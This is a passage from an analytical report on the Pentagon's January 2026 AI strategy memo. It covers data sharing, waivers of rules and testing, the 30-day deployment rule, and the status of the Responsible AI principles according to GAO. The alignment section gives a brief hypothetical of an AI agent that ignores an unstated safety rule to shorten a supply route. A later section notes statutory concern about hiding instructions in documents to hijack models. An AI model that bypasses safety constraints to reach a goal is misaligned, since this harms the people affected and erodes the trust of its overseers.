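Even so, the change is substantial. The goal of sharing data is more than 20 years old, but the deadlines and the explicit power to order a release are new. An office that refused to share used to face few consequences, and now it has to defend the decision to a senior official within a week. The Defense Innovation Board argued in 2024 that the department needed no more data strategies and should hold components accountable for existing plans. Hegseth's approach is close to that advice. He also tells program managers to enforce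 the decrees when they buy AI, which could help with the poor contracts that the board described.

### From Advana to the War Data Platform

People can use a catalog to find data, but they also need somewhere to combine it. Many in the department have used Advana, short for "advancing analytics". The comptroller's office started it in 2019 to combine incompatible databases for a financial audit, according to Breaking Defense. The Pentagon had still not passed an audit by January 2026. In her 2021 memo, Hicks made Advana the official data platform for the secretary, the deputy secretary and their senior staff. It had 111,000 registered users by January 2024, up from 40,000 when the CDAO became fully operational in 2022.

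Advana became hard to manage as people added tools to it. Andrew Mapes of the CDAO said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that many of these tools were useful to someone but may not have served the department as a whole.

The remedy came in a companion memo on 9 January, the Department of War's *Transforming Advana to Accelerate Artificial Intelligence and Enhance Auditability* (2026). MeriTalk and other outlets credited it to Hegseth, but it is on the deputy secretary's letterhead and refers to "the Secretary's priorities", so Feinberg probably issued it. It splits Advana into three programs:

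- The War Data Platform expands Advana's core, which brings data together from many systems, and gives AI agents and other applications a standard, secure way to reach that data.
- Advana for Financial Management supports the comptroller's work on the audit.
- War Data Platform Application Services sorts through everything else, moves applications to the new platform and helps components connect their own.

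The CDAO had 60 days to produce a plan for the platform. In the same period, it and the comptroller had to review every existing application and move or drop those that didn't help the audit or another critical use. The CDAO had 120 days to write formal requirements, and it must report to the deputy secretary every 45 days until the platform and the financial program are fully working.

The department wants a clean audit opinion for fiscal year 2027 on its working capital fund, through which parts of the military sell each other supplies and services, and one for the whole department for 2028. AI developers and auditors both benefit from being able to trace a number to its source, but they compete for the same engineers. The memo favors the auditors by giving the CDAO 30 days to move more Advana staff to the financial program and by putting financial, acquisition, logistics and readiness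 data first. Logistics and readiness data would help the engine model, but a team that needs drone video may have to wait.

The department has since put considerable money and effort into the platform. In June 2026 the CDAO (2026) announced that it would move GAMECHANGER, its policy search application, from the platform to GenAI.mil. Accenture Federal Services then won a five-year order worth up to $821 million to integrate the platform (Edwards, 2026, *Accenture Federal Services Wins CDAO Task Order for WDP*). In September the Department of War announced that independent examiners had found the platform's controls over financial reporting well designed and effective. Their finding reduces the testing that auditors have to do, but it isn't evidence that the military's combat or intelligence data is accurate. By November major changes to the department's audit strategy depended on the platform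 (Vincent, 2026, *Major changes to Pentagon’s financial auditing strategy hinge on War Data Platform*).

### The risks of wider access

Each additional user could leak data or have their account stolen by a spy. Combining data also creates a risk, because records of fuel deliveries, canceled leave and orders for spare parts may each be harmless but together could reveal that a unit is about to deploy. In 2020, the department told the people responsible for data to check regularly for this problem and wanted a full record of who had used which data. In 2023, it asked components to review their rules on combining and classifying data.

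Hegseth still limits releases to cleared users, and the fifth decree requires encryption and monitoring. But he doesn't mention the danger of combining data. His catalogs list data and ways to reach it at every classification level, so the catalogs themselves would be valuable to an adversary.

"Cleared users" could also include contractors. Hegseth complained at Starbase that industry partners couldn't see military data they could help exploit, but the memo doesn't address whether a company may keep the data or use it to train its commercial models. Individual contracts may settle that. Holland & Knight also expects the new rules to subject contractors' own systems more directly to the department's requirements for sharing and logging data.

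The January memo doesn't mention privacy or repeat the 2023 promise of transparent procedures to protect it. The CDAO's charter still requires the office to work with the Pentagon's privacy and civil liberties official and to safeguard personal information, and privacy law still applies. But the memo's test for access is loose. A developer who wants soldiers' medical records to predict who will leave the Army could probably claim a valid purpose.

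Poor data quality may be the most common problem. The department warned in 2020 that people who misread data because they lacked context could make fatal mistakes, and in 2023 that poor quality would undermine all its other work with data. If the Army and Navy define a "failure" differently, a model trained on both sets of records could be worse than one trained on either set alone. Hegseth doesn't mention data quality, and the Advana memo orders quality checks only for the four kinds of data that the audit needs.

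One reasonable argument for opening the data first is that new users find errors its owners never noticed. In its 2023 strategy, the department also expected data quality to improve through use. But quality improves this way only if users can report errors to someone with the time and skill to fix them, and the January memo provides no money or staff for that. A new data strategy for the whole department, which the Air Force listed as "pending" in April 2026, could fill some of these gaps.

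## How does the memo clear away rules and testing to gain speed?

Besides withheld data, the "blockers" that Hegseth wants to remove include authorizations to operate (ATOs), test and evaluation, certification, contracting, hiring and any other policy that slows experiments or fielding. He says officials should weigh the risks of going faster "as if we were at war". At Starbase, Lopez reported, Hegseth said the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks", so a late approval counts as a danger to the mission.

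The memo is ambiguous about testing. Read literally, it tells officials to remove blockers *to* test and evaluation, which could mean getting systems tested sooner, for example by giving testers better data. But the same sentence ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which seems to count testing among those policies. A test that finds a serious fault delays a system just as a slow test does, and a manager whose superiors rank projects by speed has reason to resent both.

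In its 2023 strategy, the Department of Defense also promised to remove policy barriers and wanted to automate parts of the ATO process. But it called sound testing "imperative for Responsible AI" and offered a clear route to wide adoption only to tools that passed "rigorous testing". Hegseth never orders anyone to skip a test, but apart from benchmarks for "model objectivity", his memo doesn't set out any test that an AI system must pass before people use it.

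### What the Barrier Removal Board can waive

In one sentence, the memo requires Under Secretary Michael to set up a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and may waive "non-statutory requirements" and escalate other obstacles "for immediate resolution". In his speech, Hegseth described what seems to be the same body as a "barrier removal SWAT team" that can take problems to the deputy secretary. He doesn't name the board's members or explain what evidence they need to waive a rule. He also doesn't require them to publish their waivers or set an end date for each one.

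The limit to non-statutory requirements still matters a great deal. These are examples of rules on each side of it:

| Area | Department rules the board could waive | Requirements set by statute |
|---|---|---|
| Network security | A second full review of software that another office has approved | A security program based on federal standards |
| Testing | Methods and paperwork in the department's AI testing manual | Realistic operational tests before a major weapon enters full production |
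| Contracting | Extra internal reviews before an award | Competition for most contracts |
| Data | A component's own limits on sharing | Privacy Act limits on disclosing personal records |
| Hiring | Internal sign-offs on a job offer | Preference for veterans in most federal hiring |

The boundary is less clear than the table suggests. The network security statute is the Federal Information Security Modernization Act. *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026) explains that agencies comply with it by following the Risk Management Framework, a process written by the government's standards institute. The board could probably drop some steps of that process, but if it dropped so many that nobody assessed the risk, the department would be breaking the law. Some government-wide rules, such as the main federal purchasing regulation, aren't statutes either, but a Pentagon board presumably can't set them aside on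 its own authority.

The law protects testing least for the AI tools that most staff use, such as chatbots. The requirement for operational tests applies to major weapons, so it almost certainly doesn't cover a chatbot, and the department mostly decides how much testing one gets.

The board handles obstacles one at a time, and *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a Navy engineering officer's paper for the Naval Postgraduate School, calls it a "reactive mechanism". It can clear an obstacle after a program runs into it, but the next program may run into the same one. Courtney proposes a permanent route with three levels. Chatbots and other office tools would go through automated checks in 72 hours, and aids for logistics or intelligence analysis would get a 15-day review. Autonomous weapons and targeting systems would still go through full testing.

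This seems a better design than case-by-case waivers, because the amount of checking depends on how much harm a failure could do. It would be hard to introduce, though. Courtney expects the services' testers, especially the Navy's, to resist giving up their independence, and doesn't estimate the new system's cost.

The department has since taken a similar but more careful approach to counter-drone systems, with conditions that the January memo does not set for waivers. According to *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026), a memo of 2 October 2026 tells officials to treat delay in approving these systems as an operational risk, much as Hegseth did in January. But it allows interim approvals only when testing supports a low or manageable risk. The services may skip a repeat weapons safety review only if the system, its configuration and its use are the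 same, with no material change that creates a new risk. Officials who deny a request must give their reasons in writing.

### Why security approvals are slow

The authorizing official who grants an ATO assesses how the software, its users and their procedures work together on a particular mission. Carroll explains that program managers who buy an already approved product often assume the approval comes with it, then learn that a new mission needs a new ATO.

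Hegseth's remedy is "rapid ATO reciprocity". Suppose the Air Force has approved a tool that summarizes maintenance reports, and a Navy command wants to use it. Reciprocity lets the Navy accept the Air Force's evidence and check only what is different, such as the Navy's network and the sensitivity of its reports, instead of assessing the tool from the beginning.

Reciprocity is a much older idea than the memo. Task Force Lima had recommended it for language models, and the Department of War made it one of ten principles in the cybersecurity process it announced in 2025. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, said in 2026 that her office was already overhauling ATOs and would make reciprocity fundamental to them, according to GovCIO's *Pentagon CIO Says RMF, ATO Reforms Underway*. She wants to replace checklists with continuous threat monitoring because "compliance does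 not equal security".

Carroll found that reciprocity has fallen short of its promise despite more than a decade of efforts to reform ATOs. This is partly for good reason, since a tool that is safe for office staff may not be safe on a laptop near the front. Courtney says the Army therefore needs separate assessments for its office networks and field devices. Incentives probably matter too, as they do with data hoarding, because an official who accepts another office's work may get the blame if hackers break in.

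Estimates of the delay vary widely. Courtney puts the usual wait at three to six months or longer in all three services he studied. Cameron Stanley, the head of the CDAO, said an ATO can take up to two years, long enough for an AI model to become outdated before anyone uses it (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). Carroll looked for baseline figures in public and internal government sources and found none. Without them, the department can't show how much the memo has shortened the typical approval, though it can show that particular approvals were fast.

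The department is also trying out AI agents that write some of the ATO documents, which could save a lot of tedious work. But if the documents contribute little to security, producing them faster speeds up approval without making systems safer. Carroll would rather have AI agents continuously attack each system as a hostile hacker would and report what they find. She would also make one office's ATO valid across the department for defined classes of system, with a list of exceptions such as nuclear command and control.

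### From public release to day 30

Hegseth wrote that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old". He told the CDAO to arrange with AI vendors for the latest models to be in use within 30 days of public release. The department must treat a vendor's ability to do this as a "primary procurement criterion" for models. The rule doesn't distinguish between a model that drafts emails and one that helps choose targets, and it doesn't specify whether a model has to be on every network by day 30 or just one.

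Suppose a company that already supplies GenAI.mil releases a new model on 1 June. To have it in use by 1 July, the Pentagon and the company have to get through roughly these checks:

1. **Contract.** A contracting officer confirms that the existing contract covers new versions. If it does, this takes almost no time. If it doesn't, a new purchase could easily use up the whole month.
2. **Hosting.** The company installs the model in a cloud that the department has cleared for the right kind of data. For GenAI.mil, this is Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified information.
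3. **Security.** An authorizing official decides whether the platform's existing ATO covers the new model. If so, a review of the changes may be enough. If not, the model could face the usual wait of several months.
4. **Performance.** Testers check whether the model does its intended jobs well. For a general chatbot, the CDAO can probably choose how much of this to do before release.
5. **Release.** The CDAO makes the model available, and staff watch for problems.

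Good preparation can shorten the contract, hosting and security checks. The department can write updates into contracts in advance, and Courtney suggests that GenAI.mil could hold one ATO for the whole platform instead of one for each model. Google told Nextgov (*Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars*, 2026) that it can get its software approved faster than competitors because it separates government customers by software, not in separate data centers. If an office still objects, Michael's board can waive a department rule or take the dispute to the deputy secretary.

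Performance testing is harder to speed up. The department's AI testing manual describes three stages. Government testers first try the model alone, using data that the contractor didn't train it on, then test it inside the larger system, and finally test the whole system in operational use. A set of automated questions can cover some of the first stage in a day, but testers can't automate watching how tired analysts respond to a model's suggestions over a month. Companies could give testers access before the public release so that the work doesn't all have to fit into 30 days.

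Under this pressure, the department could meet the deadline by getting a model through security and doing very little to measure its performance. eWeek's *Pentagon Adds ChatGPT Mil and Grok to Its Secure AI Platform* pointed out that security approval at Impact Level 5 covers the environment and the information a tool may handle, not the accuracy of its answers.

The Pentagon has so far struggled to meet the deadline even for unclassified work. Google's commercial customers got Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026. *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says* (Salcedo, 2026) reports that the Pentagon announced it was adding the model to GenAI.mil on 27 April. A Google executive put the gap at eight weeks, almost twice the time allowed. GenAI.mil users had been trying a preview version for several weeks by then, so the Pentagon might have come close to meeting the deadline if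 a preview counts.

New vendors took much longer. Hegseth said on 12 January that Grok would join GenAI.mil later that month, but the Pentagon did not announce its arrival until 31 August, together with ChatGPT's. Even then, ChatGPT users got GPT-5.4 Terra while waiting for the newer GPT-5.6 Terra, according to DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026).

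These delays are still short compared with the 18 months that Forecast International gives for GPT-4 to reach Microsoft's top-secret cloud. But the two periods aren't quite comparable. Hegseth counts from public release, and by that measure GPT-4 took about 14 months, from its release in March 2023 to Microsoft's announcement of the top-secret service in May 2024. Microsoft also had to build a service cut off from the internet, and later models can reuse much of that work. The fairest test of the 30-day rule will be how long the next models take to reach classified networks that already run AI.

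### What does "imperfect alignment" mean?

In the paragraph before the 30-day rule, Hegseth wrote that the danger of moving too slowly outweighs "the risks of imperfect alignment", but he didn't define alignment.

In AI research, alignment is the problem of getting a system to pursue the goals its developers and users intend. A badly aligned agent told to shorten a supply route might do so by ignoring a safety rule that nobody thought to mention. If this is what Hegseth meant, he was telling the military to accept models that sometimes behave in ways nobody wanted, because waiting for better ones would be more dangerous. Many readers familiar with AI will take the sentence this way, and the technical term fits naturally in a memo about frontier models.

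Office workers also use "alignment" to mean agreement among the people involved in a decision. In that case, Hegseth was telling officials to go ahead before every office had agreed. The surrounding paragraph supports this reading because it discusses learning speed, adoption rates and cycle times, not how models behave. Elsewhere in the memo, Hegseth uses the word for agreement between policies. He describes his orders as "aligned with America's AI Action Plan" and wants to be sure that existing AI guidance "aligns with the directives" he gives.

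The bureaucratic reading is probably right, though the evidence isn't conclusive. But it offers limited reassurance, because the offices that may disagree with a deployment include those that test systems and review their legality. If a commander can proceed without them, the military may still end up using a badly behaved model.

The sentence is also too general to be right in every case. For an assistant that fills in travel forms, a month's delay probably does more harm than an occasional mistake that its user can correct. For a system that recommends targets, one undetected fault could kill people, so a month's delay may be the smaller harm. Which harm is greater also depends on whether the military is already fighting and what it would use instead. Hegseth's rule doesn't require officials to make these distinctions, although nothing in the memo stops them from doing so.

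### The case for speed

Hegseth mainly argues that military AI will be a race "for the foreseeable future". If a rival can find targets, repair aircraft or plan an operation much faster, the US military could lose people and battles while its own tools wait for approval. This is a serious risk even if the rival's systems are imperfect.

Delay can also make AI less safe. When newer models make fewer mistakes, keeping an old one in service for another year means more errors. Delay also holds back security fixes and other corrections. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who believed civilians had died because of software problems, while fixes for known problems waited for an ATO. This is one person's account, but it shows why waiting isn't automatically cautious. Staff who lack approved tools may also turn to commercial chatbots and paste in information that should stay inside the department,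 which was one of Task Force Lima's worries.

The approval process is slow, but it isn't always careful. Assessors rarely have deep knowledge of the newest software, the threats to it, the mission and the compliance rules all at once, according to Carroll. They may check hundreds of items and miss the weakness that an attacker would use. Removing duplicate reviews of this kind would reduce safety only slightly and free scarce experts for more useful work.

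This case is stronger for cutting paperwork and repeated security reviews than for shortening performance testing. A new model may be better on average but worse at a task a unit relies on, perhaps because it follows the unit's old instructions differently. The department can't know whether an update is better for its own work until someone tests it on that work.

### Has the capacity to test kept up?

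In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, an August article for the defense site War on the Rocks, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) accept much of the case for speed, and they think the barriers the Pentagon has cleared were "long overdue for removal". They object that the department did only the easier half of the job. In May 2026 it went from one frontier AI vendor to eight on its most highly classified networks, but it didn't expand its evaluation facilities, workforce or legal staff to match.

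They point out that a military gains more from using a technology widely and well than from being first to have the most advanced version. To spread AI beyond a few enthusiastic offices, the Pentagon needs people who can test it, train users and answer legal questions. Without them, users may defer to a model because its recommendations are fluent and precise, or stop using it after it fails in ways nobody warned them about. In the second case, rushing the evaluation to meet a 30-day deadline would slow adoption.

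Kane and Chaudhry support this with high error rates from a 2025 test of whether models invent facts. AI companies have since replaced the models in that test, so the figures are a poor guide to what the military uses now. But the argument doesn't depend on those figures, because reliability still differs from task to task, and eight vendors that each release several models a year create far more combinations of model and task than one vendor did. The amount of testing grows even if every model is better than the one before.

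Before the memo, the department had already reduced one of its main sources of independent scrutiny. Congress created the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because it didn't want the services to be the only judges of their own weapons. The services run most operational tests, while the office approves the test plans for major programs and reports the results to the secretary and to Congress. In May 2025, Hegseth cut its staff from 94 to 46, leaving 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He expected to save more than $300 million a year.

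Hegseth justified the cut by citing an internal review that found redundant work and functions not required by statute. The Barrier Removal Board follows similar reasoning, treating whatever Congress hasn't required as a candidate for removal. The review may have been right about some of the duplication, and the services still have their own testers. But the office had published the department's AI testing manual only in 2024, and it lost half its staff just as the services were starting to apply the manual and most needed advice on it.

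The manual also leaves the services without a shared standard for testing. Courtney found that each service decides for itself how much evidence is enough, such as the number of test cases or the kinds of attack a model must withstand. If the Air Force certifies a model that predicts engine failures, the Navy does not have to look at the results before testing a similar model for ships. A joint standard could save more time than many individual waivers, without lowering the quality of the tests.

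Congress has ordered the department to write a common framework for assessing AI models. The defense act for fiscal year 2026, which contains several provisions on assessing AI, became law on 18 December 2025, three weeks before Hegseth signed his memo. According to Courtney, section 1533 required the secretary to set up a cross-department team by June 2026 to assess and oversee AI models. By June 2027 the team must produce the framework, including performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements and principles for ethical use.

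Section 1512 gave the department 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to write a security policy for AI. The policy must address threats such as tampering with a model, stealing it, or hiding instructions in a document to make the model obey an attacker. Section 1513 requires security standards that build on the rules defense contractors already follow, and section 1534 requires "sandboxes", separate environments where staff can experiment with AI.

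The Barrier Removal Board can't waive these requirements because they are statutory. But they don't stop the department from deploying models in the meantime, and Courtney notes that the assessment framework will come too late for the pace-setting projects. He also says that neither the act nor the testing manual makes simulated attacks a formal part of testing an AI model, so a system could pass its performance tests and still be easy for an enemy to fool.

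The department's rules have moved some way toward the critics' position. On 31 August 2026, less than two weeks after Kane and Chaudhry's article, Davies signed an instruction on software, which Harper (2026) described in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*. Components must assess the risks of each AI tool for its particular use, verify before deployment that it performs well enough, and keep monitoring it afterward. A person must review and approve any change AI makes to code that affects safety or security.

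These rules are much closer to the 2023 view of testing than to the language of the January memo. Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security, NSPM-11, also calls for reliable and controllable systems, but Kane and Chaudhry criticize it for neither assigning the work to an office nor funding it. Davies's instruction assigns the work to the components. But department instructions are non-statutory requirements, so Michael's board could in principle waive this one for a late project.

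## What became of the Pentagon's responsible AI commitments?

The Pentagon had made other promises about how it would use AI besides testing it. The best known are its AI Ethical Principles, which Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted in February 2020, during President Trump's first term. The Defense Innovation Board had proposed them four months earlier, after 15 months of consultation with companies, academics, officials and the public.

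The military already had to obey the Constitution, federal statutes and the law of war. *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* called this framework "technology-neutral" and said that AI raised new ambiguities and risks. The five principles were meant to address these in both combat and non-combat work.

Suppose the military has software that marks vehicles in drone video as possible missile launchers. The principles would apply to it roughly like this:

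| Principle | What the department promised | What it could mean for the drone software |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Staff use appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI | An officer who approves a strike can't blame the software |
| Equitable | The department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias | Developers check whether it mistakes one region's civilian trucks for launchers |
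| Traceable | The relevant staff understand the technology and can audit its methods, data sources and design | Investigators can find out which images trained it |
| Reliable | Each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests it for those uses throughout its life | Testers try it in snow before a unit takes it from the desert to the Arctic |
| Governable | The department can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and can shut down a system that misbehaves | Operators can turn it off if it starts marking school buses |

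Some of the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI are concrete enough for an inspector to find a system in breach of them, for instance because nobody has defined its uses or it has no off switch. The first principle is vaguer. The Next Web's *Pentagon unveils toothless ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020) objected that the principles had little detail, and that people could interpret the first one's "appropriate levels of judgment and care" in many ways.

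### From five principles to 64 tasks

The principles didn't tell anyone what to do on Monday morning, so the department spent the next two years writing a plan. As the Department of Defense (2021) explained in a memo that Deputy Secretary Hicks signed on 26 May, the principles apply to AI "of any scale", in warfighting and in business. The memo also set out six tenets for putting them into practice:

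- governance, with clear oversight and accountability in each component and across the department;
- warfighter trust, through training for users and tests that include real-time monitoring and user feedback;
- the product and acquisition lifecycle, meaning tools and policies for managing risk from the start of a project;
- requirements validation, so that the official list of what a new system must do includes Responsible AI;
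- an "ecosystem" of cooperation with universities, companies and allies;
- a workforce with the right skills.

Hicks created a Responsible AI Working Council, with colonels or civilians of equal rank from more than a dozen offices, including the legal, testing and privacy offices. It had 150 days, until 23 October 2021, to finish a detailed plan. The department published the plan, the *Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway*, in June 2022, about eight months after the deadline.

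The Pathway turned the tenets into 64 "lines of effort", or tasks, and assigned each to an organization. GAO describes the arrangement as central guidance with decentralized execution. The CDAO provides policy and advice, and the components find the people and money to carry out their own tasks. One of the first tasks they completed was appointing or hiring Responsible AI leads.

### Does trust speed adoption?

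The department presented this work as a way to adopt AI faster, arguing that people hesitate to use systems they don't trust. A commander who doesn't know how often a drone's software fails in snow may sensibly leave it off. With reliable test results, the commander can tell when to rely on it.

Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology holds a strong version of this view. He thinks people should consider Responsible AI "the same as operationally effective AI" (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*).

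The argument is stronger for some systems than for others. More than a million people tried GenAI.mil within months of its launch, while much of the Pathway was still unfinished, probably because a badly drafted email does little harm. Hesitation should matter much more for software that helps choose targets. Even there, the department has little evidence that the Pathway increased adoption. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026), GAO found that the CDAO counted finished tasks but had no measures of how well the department was implementing Responsible AI.

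### What Hegseth wrote about "Responsible AI"

Hegseth addresses responsible AI in only one paragraph of the January memo. Its heading puts "Responsible AI" in quotation marks and continues "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". He doesn't identify any idealists or any policy he considers utopian, and he doesn't mention the Ethical Principles or the Pathway.

Hegseth begins the paragraph by saying that diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and "social ideology" have no place in the department. He concludes that the military must not use models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with "objectively truthful responses". He also rejects models whose suppliers restrict lawful military uses, and orders new contract language to prevent such restrictions. The CDAO had 90 days, until 9 April 2026, to establish "benchmarks for model objectivity" as a primary criterion for buying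 AI. It must also bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the memo, but has no deadline for doing so.

At Starbase, Hegseth came closer to a definition when he said responsible AI meant "objectively truthful AI capabilities employed securely and within the laws" that govern the department.

Hegseth's definition keeps part of Esper's 2020 principles. Esper also wanted testers to check that systems were secure, and an officer who breaks the law of war is still responsible. But Hegseth's definition doesn't require anyone to specify what a system is for, keep records of how it was built or make sure that people can shut it down.

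The definition also seems to have been written with chatbots in mind, whereas Esper's principles cover navigation systems and drone swarms as well. Truthfulness is a sensible standard for a program that answers questions, but it is harder to apply to systems that may never make a statement.

The equitable principle is about unintended bias, which in military software is often a technical fault, although the principle's name makes it look like the most obvious target for an attack on DEI. If the drone software mistakes farm trucks for launchers because its developers trained it on too few pictures of farms, it is biased as the 2020 principles use the word, and it isn't objective in any useful sense under the 2026 strategy, so an official could fix the fault under either policy.

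### Could anyone measure objectivity?

AI companies adjust nearly all their commercial models after initial training so that the models follow instructions, express uncertainty or refuse dangerous requests. Hegseth doesn't explain which of these adjustments count as ideological. If a model declines to rank targets, a critic might blame ideology, while its developer might say the model isn't accurate enough for the job.

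The CDAO could test for "objectivity" in several ways, each measuring something different. The simplest is to ask factual questions with agreed answers, such as the range of a particular missile, and count the errors. This would be easy and useful, but it would measure accuracy, which the department needed to test anyway.

Testers could look for political bias by asking a model to argue for a policy and then against it, and comparing how well it argues each side. They could also ask the same question while posing as users with opposite political views, and see whether the facts in the answer change. Someone would still have to judge whether two answers are equally fair, and their own politics could affect that judgment.

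Forecasts would be more relevant to intelligence work. A model might estimate the chance that a country will move troops to a border within three months. Across many such forecasts, about 70% of the events it rates at 70% should happen. This is a good test of judgment on questions that have no agreed answer at the time. But the results take months to arrive, and Hegseth wants each new model in use within 30 days.

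Mark Dalton, who directs technology policy at a free-market think tank, accepted in the R Street Institute's *Tech leader* that military AI must get its facts right. But he asked what objectivity would mean when a model assesses an adversary's intentions or recommends which targets to hit first, and he called the 90-day deadline unrealistic. The question about targets is harder because it may have no objectively true answer. Whether to strike a bridge before a radar depends on what the commander wants to achieve and what risks are acceptable.

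The CDAO could borrow from Trump's July 2025 order on ideological bias in AI, which calls for models that prioritize accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty, according to the law firm McCarter & English (2026). But the CDAO had few military tests to start from. *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found that only about 2% of published AI benchmarking studies concerned defense, and that most of these dealt with cyberattacks or biosecurity. The department had guidelines for testing AI but no active collection of benchmarks to go with them.

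In March 2026, four weeks before the deadline, the Pentagon was still looking for a system to run such tests. Military Times' *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (2026) reported that the Defense Innovation Unit and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence wanted one that could check new models against "mission-specific benchmarks" as companies released them.

The CDAO doesn't appear to have published an objectivity benchmark by 9 April or since. Hegseth didn't tell it to publish one, so it may have an internal version. But companies can't design a model to meet a standard they haven't seen, and a company that loses a contract because of an unclear test has good reason to protest. The department has continued to add models from new vendors to its networks. Either those models passed a test the public can't examine, or objectivity isn't yet the "primary" criterion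 Hegseth wanted.

### Are the Ethical Principles still in force?

The Pentagon's 2020 AI ethical principles appear to remain in effect. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth could revoke them by memo, but the strategy memo he signed in January 2026 rescinds nothing. The 2021 memo on implementing responsible AI and the 2022 Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway also seem to remain in effect.

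The January memo has few direct conflicts with these documents. A project manager could buy a model on Hegseth's terms, deploy it within 30 days and still follow all five principles if the testing and record-keeping were finished in time. The principles are under pressure because 30 days may be too short for that work.

GAO's report of 14 October 2026 supports this reading. It describes Responsible AI in the present tense as the way the department implements its Ethical Principles, and it places the January memo at the end of a series of guidance documents that began in 2019. It says Hegseth "clarified" that Responsible AI means using models free from suppliers' restrictions on lawful uses. GAO doesn't set the department's policy, but the department agreed to GAO's recommendations to strengthen the Responsible AI program, which would make little sense if the program had ended.

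The Department of the Air Force lists the 2021 memo and the Pathway among the guidance on its AI strategy page. The Pentagon's website now labels the 2020 announcement as part of a "historical collection" that may be outdated, but this seems to be a standard notice on old press releases.

The principles could still change. CDAO officials told GAO that their policy branch plans to write new AI policy or revise existing policy, and is comparing real uses of AI with current rules to find gaps and risks. Together with Hegseth's order to bring older guidance into line, this lets the office rewrite the principles without publicly announcing that it is dropping them. No rewritten version appears to be public yet.

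Congress limits how far the department could rewrite its AI ethics principles. The Department of War traces them partly to a mandate from Congress to develop "appropriate ethical, legal, and other policies" for AI. The defense act for fiscal year 2026 more specifically requires the new framework for assessing models to include "compliance with ethical principles", according to the law's text in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")*, 2025). The law doesn't name the five principles of 2020, so the team writing the framework, led by the head of the CDAO, could choose different ones.

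The department must use the framework to assess all its "major" AI systems by 1 January 2028. A system counts as major only if it has at least 500 users a year and meets other conditions. GenAI.mil easily passes the user threshold, but a targeting program with 200 trained operators wouldn't, even though its mistakes could be far more serious.

### What GAO found in October 2026

GAO began its review in September 2024, after a Senate committee asked how the department was implementing and overseeing its Responsible AI guidance. GAO's auditors examined policies and CDAO records, spoke to officials and surveyed ten components about one use of AI each.

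The CDAO had counted 378 uses of AI across the department by February 2026. CDAO officials told GAO that the true total was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). So six years after Esper adopted the principles, the department had no complete list of the systems they apply to.

By April 2026 the department had finished 35 of the Pathway's 64 tasks, or about 55%. Bureaucracy Times compared this with the goals in one of the department's management plans, which called for finishing 56% by the end of fiscal year 2024, 76% a year later and 84% by 30 September 2026. The department was still just short of the first goal 18 months after the deadline, and it would have had to finish 19 more tasks in about five months to reach the third.

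These percentages are a crude measure of progress, because appointing an official and building a difficult testing tool each count as one task. GAO's findings about staff are easier to interpret. In 2023 the department authorized ten positions for the CDAO's Responsible AI Division, including an AI ethicist, but by February 2026 it had filled only three. Officials thought they were unlikely to fill the others while the CDAO reorganized after its move under Emil Michael. In May 2026 Andrew Mapes told Federal News Network that the move had left the office "much more focused on execution of capability". The unfilled positions may be one result of that change in focus.

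The Responsible AI Working Council, which Hicks had created to coordinate the department's responsible AI work, didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed other work, including a generative AI toolkit and government-wide guidance on AI risks. Since that work also concerns responsible AI, the gap seems to reflect a shortage of people more than a loss of interest.

The gap in the council's meetings still caused problems that the council could have helped with, according to officials from four components who spoke to GAO. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports two of GAO's examples. The Joint Staff had difficulty coordinating tasks from the Pathway, and the Air Force struggled to learn from other components while it built its own oversight system. The council has resumed meeting but has no charter setting out its duties or how often it should meet, and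 GAO warned that it could lapse again.

The survey covered the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps and five agencies and commands, with cases that included automatic target recognition and AI agents. Nine of the ten had at least begun to set up oversight bodies in their guidance. Oversight of the systems themselves was patchier:

- Four respondents said that no requirements for their system matched the Responsible AI tenets.
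- Four had not identified its operational risks.
- Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor its outputs after deployment.

Comments from some components explain why the principles are hard to follow. The Marine Corps couldn't get the department's Responsible AI tools in its classified environment, where the most dangerous systems are likely to run. The Air Force complained that companies disclosed too little about the data and algorithms behind their proprietary models. This makes the traceable principle hard to follow, and the problem will grow as the department relies more on commercial models.

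GAO cautioned that the ten cases can't represent the whole department. They also can't show the January memo's effects, because the components answered GAO's survey between June and August 2025, before Hegseth signed the memo, though GAO updated its summaries of the cases until March 2026.

GAO recommended that the department write a charter for the council and address the division's staffing. The department agreed to both by email. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out older recommendations on AI, a sign of how slowly the department has acted on its promises. In response to one of those recommendations, the department said in August 2024 that it would identify its AI jobs by September 2026 but needed more money to carry out the recommendation in full. A year later, GAO had received no further information.

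### How much of the decline did the memo cause?

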